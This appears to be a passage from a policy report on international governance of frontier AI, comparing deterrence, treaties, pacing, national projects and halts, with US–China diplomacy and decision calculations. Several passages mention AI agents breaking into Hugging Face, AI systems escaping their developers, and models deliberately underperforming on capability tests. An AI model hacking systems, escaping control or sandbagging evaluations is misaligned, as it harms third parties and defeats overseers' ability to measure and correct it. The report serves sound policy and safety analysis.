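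**Escalation.** The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. China might accept the possibility of American dominance rather than take that risk. The United States showed restraint in a similar position in 1963 and 1964, when officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but China tested its first bomb without interference. If both sides take the threat seriously, each may want to strike before the other does. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on superintelligence itself, and note that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to being left behind. They are right that refusing to discuss sabotage won't prevent it. But a doctrine that treats attacks on data centres as normal could also make governments quicker to launch one on bad evidence.

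### Does deterrence replace an agreement?

In its minimal form MAIM needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja call it "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements and say its more stable forms include verification. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to attack but is supposed to win those inspections by threatening to attack. He would set the red lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which rivals can observe. MAIM would then start to resemble a way of enforcing an agreement to halt development.

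Barnett and Scher give another reason deterrence is unlikely to last by itself. Each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see in and interfere. An agreement could give those governments direct access, so that companies could secure their models properly. In war games that Abecassis has attended, the two sides constantly sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, but more slowly. That might still provide some extra time, but agreeing on a pace would be a safer way to get it.

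Some strategists would rather make a rival's lead less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that an attack or a temporary disadvantage seems less decisive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats of preventive war. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only while projects are easy to damage. Resilience would calm a state that fears conquest, but it would do nothing about an AI that escapes its developers.

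### Force under MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty includes an explicit threat of attack. Under Article XI, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then order closer monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" against anyone, signatory or not, if there is credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members must first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not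 to retaliate, and the council reviews each attack afterwards.

One objection is that this could start the war it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states would consider such attacks anyway, and that written limits make abuse less likely and the threat clearer. They cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the American and British air strikes on Iraq in 1998. Both countries were much weaker than their attackers, and neither had nuclear weapons. The attack on Iran in June 2025 also hindered verification, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon afterwards.

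The promise not to retaliate would be the hardest to keep, since few governments could accept the bombing of their own territory as legitimate. The promise also wouldn't bind states outside the treaty. The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and most governments would not count a training run as one.

The council's consensus rule makes enforcement harder against the two states that matter most, the United States and China. Either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, a finding against itself, or a finding that its own attack was unjustified. If one accused the other, the council would probably deadlock, leaving the accuser to choose between using force and resuming its own development. A threat to resume development is far more credible than a threat to attack a nuclear power.

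States would have less need for force if a violator had to rebuild more before it could develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give sanctions time to work. They rejected this because it would also end most present uses of AI. Their plan leaves the chips running, even though this gives other states less warning.

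## Who would have to agree

The United States and China could each defeat most agreements on frontier AI by refusing to join. American companies build the leading models and own most of the computing power, so an agreement without the United States would cover very little frontier development. If China stayed out, an agreement would restrict its members while their closest competitor, recently about seven months behind, kept developing AI.

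| Option | Smallest workable coalition | Main legal acts | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral control | The United States and China, with the chip-making states to enforce the rules on outsiders | An international agreement and a licensing law in each country | Either government; Congress |
| Pacing within the American lead | The United States, or its few frontier companies | A statute, or antitrust relief for a deal between companies | The president; Congress; any leading company that won't join a voluntary deal |
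| National single project | The United States | A statute and a budget | Congress; the courts; a rival prepared to attack |
| Allied single project | The United States and the chip-making states | A treaty and a ban on competing projects in each member state | The Senate; the main chip-making states |
| Worldwide single project | The United States, China and the chip-making states | A treaty, and laws closing or merging national projects | Either superpower |
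| Halt | The United States and China at first, then every state with enough chips | An international agreement and national bans on training and research | Either superpower; later, any state that could catch up |

States that make chips or chipmaking equipment can extend an agreement to countries that never signed it. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands sell chips and equipment only to states that follow the rules, a developer elsewhere can't easily build a frontier data centre. If one of them stays out, it can profit by supplying buyers the others refuse. American equipment makers complained about this after October 2022, because the United States restricted their sales to China months before Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own companies.

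Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips, but it isn't a UN member, and China would reject a treaty that treated it as a state. Diplomats solved this problem in 2002, when Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory".

Britain, France, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have researchers, or money and electricity, and could become serious competitors if the leading countries stopped. Their agreement would matter more for a ten-year halt than for a slowdown of a few months.

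Other states would struggle to impose limits on AI development without the superpowers. The European Union could close its market to unsafe models, and the Netherlands could stop the Dutch company ASML from servicing its lithography machines in TSMC's factories. But ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against the company.

### Treaties, statutes and antitrust law

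An American president can make a binding agreement in three ways. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all vote. A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in both houses. A sole executive agreement needs only the president's signature, but it must rest on powers the president already has. A 1961 law bars the executive from limiting American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested whether the law covers AI models, but an agreement on military AI would probably need one or the other.

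A US agreement with China would not by itself bind companies such as OpenAI. Congress would usually have to pass a licensing law or a ban, and it could weaken the agreement in the process. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, but the law that put it into effect lets the president refuse a surprise inspection on grounds of national security. A similar clause for AI would let the president close any data centre to inspectors, and China would want the same right. Because the Constitution overrides treaties, judges might also strike down a ban on publishing AI research, such as the one in MIRI's draft, as a restriction of free speech.

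A national project would also need Congress to agree. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without legal authority. The government must also pay for any property it takes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost about half of what the federal government spends in a year. Contracts would be far cheaper but would leave the companies with more control.

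Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could face antitrust suits, because American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Congress could exempt them. The Justice Department could also promise not to sue, but customers still could. The Defense Production Act has offered another route, allowing makers of medical supplies in 2020 to coordinate at the government's request with a legal defence against antitrust claims. Companies would not need an exemption if a statute ordered them all to slow down.

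China has fewer formal obstacles. The Standing Committee of its legislature ratifies treaties and follows the Communist Party's leadership. Companies already have to register generative AI models before offering them to the public. Xi Jinping would make the hard decision, which is whether to admit foreign inspectors.

### Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large share of the world's AI computing power, did not sign.

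The signatories agreed on four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

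Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that dismissed its auditor would not break the law. According to its text, though, laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The outside audit may be the most useful part, because an auditor already working in each company could later report to a regulator.

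Trump opposes global regulation of AI. He rejected any international scheme at the UN on 22 September, and on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that global rules could stifle the technology, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position at a summit in India. But Trump has been willing to make AI agreements directly with Xi. He seems to object more to international bodies than to deals, so an executive agreement between the two leaders is easier to imagine than a new treaty organisation.

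Some members of Congress want much more regulation than Trump does, but none of the three options has majority support there. The Sanders–Casar ban has little chance of passing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a more modest bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment. Such testing would be part of the national layer of multilateral control. The Senate has also protected the states' right to act, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three such laws described the AI incidents of summer 2026 as a warning shot.

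The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. This should give supporters of regulation more influence over budgets and hearings. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and a treaty would still need many Republican votes in the Senate.

### Beijing

China's government calls for international rules more readily than the US government does. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the UN should have the central role and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In July Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. A year earlier China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

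China would benefit from such rules. It has more support among developing countries at the UN than it would have in a group led by the United States, and a norm of sharing AI widely would make American export controls harder to defend. None of these proposals would limit Chinese training runs or let in foreign inspectors. China might still accept such terms if the United States did too, but no American president has offered to.

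### What the two governments have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue". The two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs.

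China's commerce ministry said that Chinese and US officials had already held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, before the summit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

Both sides promised to hold another round of the dialogue in November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Bessent's account of that meeting nor the Chinese one mentions a session of the dialogue. The November round may have been postponed, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

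Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but it leaves out the military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. It would be very hard to verify, because an officer who spends two seconds approving an AI's list of targets would also count as involved.

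The incident channel is more useful, though unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI version could cover any agent that escapes its developer's control and reaches computers abroad. Companies would also have to alert their own governments quickly, but in July OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

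These agreements do not slow anyone's AI development. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The leaders' next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

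### The United Nations and the other states

Many other governments want stronger controls. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June that AI could do catastrophic damage, on its own or through human misuse, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). On 21 September the panel said that current safeguards were "unravelling". The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". On 23 September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

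Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, backed a declaration of 21 September that AI must stay under human control. The declaration may be the same text as the call for mandatory testing that the Dutch government published a day later, given the dates and the number of signatories.

| Declaration | Signed by | United States | China |
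|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023, on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the European Union | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025, on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| Military AI summit, 2026 | About a third of the countries attending | No | No |
| Call for mandatory testing, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | No | No |

Both superpowers signed the Bletchley declaration, which recognised a danger but did not require them to do anything specific about it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for international limits on unacceptable uses and behaviour. Its supporters include 11 former heads of state and ministers, who can sign such a text without having to carry it out.

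The military declaration is also relevant to an allied project. According to Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), delegates said tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Those countries would be even more reluctant to commit their chip industries to a project in which Washington held most of the votes.

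### What the public wants

Most Americans want more AI regulation, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% said not far enough, and 21% said too far. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. In that poll, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

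Support for a halt is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. This figure combines supporters of a permanent ban with supporters of a conditional halt. None of these three questions covered whether people would accept the same limits if China ignored them. The polls predate the Hugging Face attack, so they may understate current concern.

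Chinese respondents are much more optimistic about AI than American ones. In a 2024 Ipsos poll across 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States agreed that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. Even so, the Chinese government is probably under less public pressure to slow AI development, and it doesn't have to win elections.

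### What states without frontier laboratories would want

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so a halt or a licensing system would change little for them at first. They would give up the right to build frontier AI later, and some would have to admit inspectors or stop trading in chips. In return they would want access to the best permitted models, computing power and training for their own researchers, some of the profits, and a vote on the rules. Guterres argues that AI could "compress decades of development into years" if countries share it widely.

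For poorer countries, money would be the least valuable part of an agreement for now. If frontier companies earned $200 billion a year and paid 2% of it into a fund, the fund would receive $4 billion a year, or about 67 cents for each of the six billion people outside the United States, China and the European Union. If AI later produced $10 trillion a year, the same 2% would be worth about $33 a person. Poorer countries therefore have a reason to secure a fixed percentage early, while the leading states still consider it cheap.

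Access would be worth more if it were reliable. When US government intervention took two leading American models offline in June 2026, a hospital system that depended on one of them would have had no say. A reserve like the one the IAEA keeps for nuclear fuel could partly solve this. Since 2019 the agency has stored reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off. An AI reserve could consist of computing power in several neutral countries, running models that no single government could withdraw. But each site would hold model weights worth stealing, so the host countries would need very good security, and the reserve might have to use models somewhat behind the frontier.

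The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It restricted trade with countries that had not joined and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch to substitutes, and every UN member eventually ratified the treaty.

Benefit-sharing can also drive away the state that has to pay for it. President Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea treaty in 1982, mainly over terms that would have shared seabed revenue and mining technology through an international authority. Negotiators weakened those terms in 1994, but the United States has still not joined. The US Senate would probably resist an AI fund for the same reasons. Selling access at cost, or donating computing power, would be easier to pass than a tax paid to an international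 body.

### How close each option is

Of the three options, multilateral control is the closest to what governments already accept. The US and Chinese governments have both discussed testing models before release, the American companies have agreed to outside audits, and a group of smaller states wants common rules. But the audits are voluntary, neither government has accepted foreign verification, and Trump rejects the international body that would supervise national regulators. A realistic agreement in the next two years would be a bilateral one covering test methods and incident reports, which would be useful but fall far short of control. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks such an agreement could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

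Pacing would need only American consent at the start. The heads of several leading companies support it, so a voluntary deal is possible if the government protects the companies from antitrust suits. A mandatory slowdown would need a president who wanted one, or two-thirds of each house of Congress to override a veto.

A national project requires no foreign consent, but Trump wants the companies to police themselves, and neither he nor Congress is trying to take them over. The government could still gain much of that control gradually through contracts and security rules. An allied project requires trust between allies, which has weakened since 2025. A worldwide project requires the United States and China to hand over their best models to each other, and the Baruch Plan failed over a similar exchange.

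A halt has more support among the public than among governments. No government of a country with a leading frontier developer has endorsed one, and the smaller states that issued the September call asked for testing and verification instead. Both superpowers would have to outlaw work by some of their most valuable companies, and each now regards that work as a source of national strength.

### What an accident or new evidence could change

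After a disaster or near-disaster, governments have sometimes agreed quickly to communicate, but the limits they then accepted left the main activity in place. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves took until 1994 and relies mostly on countries reviewing one another's reports. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them to continue underground.

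The Hugging Face attack seems to have had an effect of this kind. About ten weeks after OpenAI traced it, the United States had an incident channel with China and a voluntary accord at home. After a worse accident, the United States could adopt mandatory monitoring, federal licensing and a temporary pause on internal research agents within months, since a single act of Congress would be enough if the president agreed. An agreement with China would take longer, but the two leaders could announce matching pauses before their diplomats finished drafting it.

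The type of accident would matter as much as its size. If terrorists used a model with published weights to make a pathogen, governments would probably restrict access to models and biological materials, a response that fits a club of AI powers better than a halt. If an AI system escaped and its developer visibly couldn't stop it, the case for pacing or a halt would be much stronger. If American AI agents damaged Chinese power grids and Beijing believed it was deliberate, the accident could start a conflict and end cooperation. A working incident channel would reduce this risk, so it is worth finishing even if neither government will discuss limits.

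New evidence could also persuade governments to act without a disaster, if rivals could check it for themselves. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and satellite data soon confirmed it. States agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had fully settled the cause. But manufacturers were developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, and no government expected those chemicals to help it win a war. For AI, a comparable finding might be an experiment in which Chinese and American laboratories each saw their own best models evade every available safeguard. That could convince both governments that the risk was high. They would still need a way to obtain some of AI's benefits without exceeding the agreed limit, and a reason to believe that the other side had stopped.

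## Combining the options in sequence

A government can build the means to stop AI development, slow down while it negotiates, and choose between common rules, a single project and a halt once it knows more. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues that Google's April 2025 safety plan works only if at least eight conditions all hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the plan would have a 43% chance of working (0.9^8). A plan that keeps alternatives open, as this one does, needs fewer things to go right at once. The order of the steps still matters, because some early steps make later ones harder.

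### MIRI's off switch

Barnett and Scher would first build an off switch, meaning the equipment, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Building it would not itself halt AI development, so governments could start before they agreed that a halt was necessary. MIRI warns that construction could take years. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues for building government capacity early, on the grounds that taxpayers would bear the cost and AI companies would hardly be affected.

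The technical part requires knowing where the chips are and being able to control what they do. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh suggests a less drastic option than unplugging them. Engineers would develop a package that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, and test it on small sites. The government would train a few thousand vetted people to install and audit it. Companies could keep selling AI services during a halt, so they would have less reason to lobby against one. The package would not stop research agents, though, since they run on finished models.

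Barnett and Scher leave open whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow. The government's intervention against two models in June 2026 suggests that it can interrupt a public service, but stopping research inside a company would be harder. The simplest off switch would work only within the United States. Barnett and Scher mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible holders of a worldwide switch. China would be unlikely to trust the US government with it, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto the Council's use of it. The switch would also need protection, because a hacker or a misaligned AI could use it to shut down other AI systems.

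Once somebody triggers the switch, the halt could have three stages:

1. An emergency response deals with any immediate danger, such as an AI that has escaped from its developer.
2. A pause of months or years gives governments time to negotiate and set up inspections.
3. A moratorium of years or decades gives researchers time to make advanced AI safe.

Governments could skip the emergency stage by acting before anything went wrong. The United States could begin the pause alone, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons took two and a half years, so diplomats would have to reach an agreement much faster.

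The moratorium would end when researchers could show that development was safe. Barnett and Scher leave open who would then build advanced AI, and list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their proposal.

### The AI Futures Project's plans

The AI Futures Project has a set of plans for different degrees of political support. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, estimated how much time three of the plans would give researchers.

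| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The United States, China and eventually everyone else | As long as the halt lasts | A halt that holds |
| A | The United States and China, then other states | About 10 years | A verified agreement to develop AI slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A lead of at least a year, and ways to hinder rivals |
| C | A leading company that takes the danger seriously | 2–9 months | A lead over less careful companies |
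| D | A few employees of a company that doesn't | Very little | Some computing power for safety research |

In Lifland's sequence, the United States would first pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. It would turn to Plan B only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The United States would then resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Marsh's version of Plan B includes sabotaging Chinese projects.

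The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A as a detailed scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, explains the main steps:

- In 2029 the two countries reach an agreement. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit.
- In the early 2030s companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.
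- In the mid-2030s development pauses at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people. These systems work on alignment for years inside data centres designed to prevent their escape.
- Around 2040, if researchers are very confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them control over nuclear weapons and other powers of last resort. Superintelligence follows.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States makes only wise choices in the scenario, so it shows how the steps could fit together but gives little indication of how likely they are. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. That motive is plausible, but China's losing position also gives the United States a reason to refuse.

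The plan is limited to about a decade because agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years before the United States left it. Under a longer plan, secret projects would also have more time to succeed, and dangerous training would come to need fewer chips.

The fallback is the weakest part of the sequence. Plan B needs a lead of at least a year, but the American lead has averaged about seven months, and a six-month opening pause could reduce it to one month. China could therefore benefit just by prolonging the talks. The United States could limit this risk by pausing for one month at a time and renewing the pause only if China took agreed steps, such as admitting inspectors.

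Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises people who want companies or countries to stop unilaterally without planning for a race that continues anyway. If there is no global pause, Alexander wants the careful companies to save their lead until just before superintelligence, when they can study AI close to that level. Lifland does have a fallback, but any lead the United States uses for a pause now won't be available then. Suppose a deal would provide ten years for safety work. A six-month pause now then gains time on average if it raises the chance of a deal by more than five percentage points (6 months out of 120). If a month of research just before superintelligence is worth three months now, the pause has to raise the chance by more than 15 points.

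### What should trigger a pause?

Governments could agree to pause when a model passes a capability test, when an accident happens, or on a fixed date.

| Trigger | How it could cause a needless pause | How it could miss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model has a dangerous ability but good safeguards | The test omits the important ability, or the model hides it |
| Accident | An ordinary security failure looks like an AI escaping control | The first clear accident is already a catastrophe |
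| Date | Progress is slower than expected | AI becomes dangerous before the date |

Barnett and Scher mention two tests for deciding when a model is too dangerous to spread: whether it makes AI research five times as fast, and whether OpenAI would rate it "Critical". OpenAI has since rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity. If governments had tied a pause to that rating, they would now have to decide whether hacking ability alone justified a pause. MIRI also warns that models may deliberately do badly on tests.

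An accident would be more persuasive, but people interpret accidents differently. After the Hugging Face attack, some observers wanted a slowdown, while OpenAI concluded that it needed better monitoring. A fixed date avoids such disputes and nobody can manipulate it, though whoever chooses it has to guess how fast AI will improve. It would work best as a backstop, with a pause starting automatically unless inspectors had confirmed by then that certain safeguards were in place.

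The right trigger also depends on how long the pause would last. Suppose that a missed danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless one-month pause. If the pause would prevent the danger, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.1%. A needless ten-year halt would do 120 times as much harm as a one-month pause, so the chance would have to exceed 12%. This is a good reason to give the off switch several levels, as Barnett and Scher suggest. Weak evidence could trigger a month's investigation, and governments would need much stronger evidence for a long halt. But if they used even the lowest level too often, officials would start to ignore the alarms.

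### Who interprets an ambiguous signal?

The company that built a model understands it best but has the most to lose from a pause. If the United States and China decide together, the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose they judge independently, and each has an 80% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless event for one.

| Who must vote for a pause | Chance of pausing for a real danger | Chance of a needless pause |
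|---|---|---|
| Either country | 96% | 19% |
| Both countries | 64% | 1% |
| Two out of three, with an equally reliable independent panel | 90% | 3% |

If both countries had to agree, as MIRI's draft treaty requires for most decisions, they would miss about a third of real dangers. An independent panel would help a lot, if the two governments could agree on its members. They could also let either country start a 30-day pause and require two votes out of three to extend it. A country might abuse this right to hold back its rival's best model, so each pause should apply to both sides, and each country should be allowed to start only a few a year.

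In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far anyone has got, so faster development could make the world more stable. A slowdown could prolong this uncertainty unless it came with inspections, which would let each side know more about the other than it does now. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that fast development is already leading companies to cut corners, which is a reason not to end the uncertainty by racing.

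### Steps that are hard to undo

A national project could make a later treaty easier in some ways. The government would have one organisation to stop instead of several, and would know exactly what its own side was doing. China might also be more willing to negotiate if it expected to lose the race. But Marsh points out that a stronger position could make the United States less interested in a deal. After years of racing, both countries would also have more chips to account for and more reason to hide them.

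If the project won before any agreement, the United States could impose a halt on everyone else. MIRI thinks this would carry a much greater risk of authoritarian lock-in than one that states had negotiated earlier. A national project probably makes a fair treaty harder, and the government could get some of the same benefits from a chip register and inspectors inside the companies.

Plan A could also be hard to undo, because it slows software progress while the stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and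 less than a day in 2040.

Plan A proposes to deter cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country regularly sent them permission to continue. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres and expect to lose its own.

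Forethought doubts that a government would carry this out. By 2040 the United States would have 1.75 times as much computing power as China in the exposed data centres. If both sides lost those, they would have only the chips they had in storage, and the United States would have ten times as many as China. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing an American violation, and would do so only if it still believed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was worse.

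Forethought would prefer to stop the growth in computing power and let software improve slowly. States could add chips later if this proved too risky, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. However, new algorithms are more likely than new chips to leak to secret projects. MIRI's draft would restrict both chips and research.

Weak rules can delay stronger ones by making a problem seem solved. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved nuclear tests underground, which removed most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has never taken effect. The Montreal Protocol's rules did become stronger. At first they required members only to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, but members met regularly to review the evidence and agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out.

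An AI rule is more likely to lead to stronger ones if it provides for inspectors, records and scheduled reviews. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly because the company would gain practice in slowing down. But a federal law that only required companies to publish reports, and stopped states from going further, could satisfy voters without giving anyone the means to do more.

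### Five beliefs that affect the choice

| Belief | A low value favours | A high value favours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control | Common rules or a single project | A halt |
| Years of safety work needed | Pacing, or using an existing lead | A halt, unless the work would take too long for one to last |
| Length of the lead | An early agreement with rivals | Slowing down alone, or a national project |
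| Reliability of verification | A national project, or slowing down within the lead | Common rules, a worldwide project or a halt |
| Danger of concentrated power | A single project | Common rules for many developers, or a halt |

A simple calculation shows how the beliefs interact. Losing everything that superintelligence could provide counts as a loss of 100 points. The risk of losing control starts at p and falls evenly to zero over Y years of safety work. One country leads by L years, and an agreement would hold with probability v. The expected loss from abuse of a national project is c points, and the loss if a rival won by cheating would be d points.

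Suppose that common rules provide three years for safety work and a halt provides all Y. Each year costs two points under a halt, as in the earlier calculation of when waiting is worthwhile, and one point under common rules, because some development continues. The expected losses are:

- for a national project, p(1 − L/Y) + c
- for common rules, v[p(1 − 3/Y) + 3] + (1 − v)(p + d)
- for a halt, 2vY + (1 − v)(p + d)

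These formulas assume that if an agreement breaks down, it will have gained no time. In practice, it might hold for several useful years first, or leave behind a dangerous stock of unused chips. The beliefs of the three people below are invented but plausible.

| | Mainly fears losing control | Mainly fears a rival's victory | Mainly fears abuse of power at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing control (p) | 50% | 10% | 10% |
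| Years of safety work (Y) | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Lead (L) | 6 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| Chance an agreement holds (v) | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Harm from abuse at home (c) | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| Harm if a rival cheats and wins (d) | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Loss from a national project | 57.5 | **8.7** | 31.7 |
| Loss from common rules | 44.6 | 28.9 | **11.8** |
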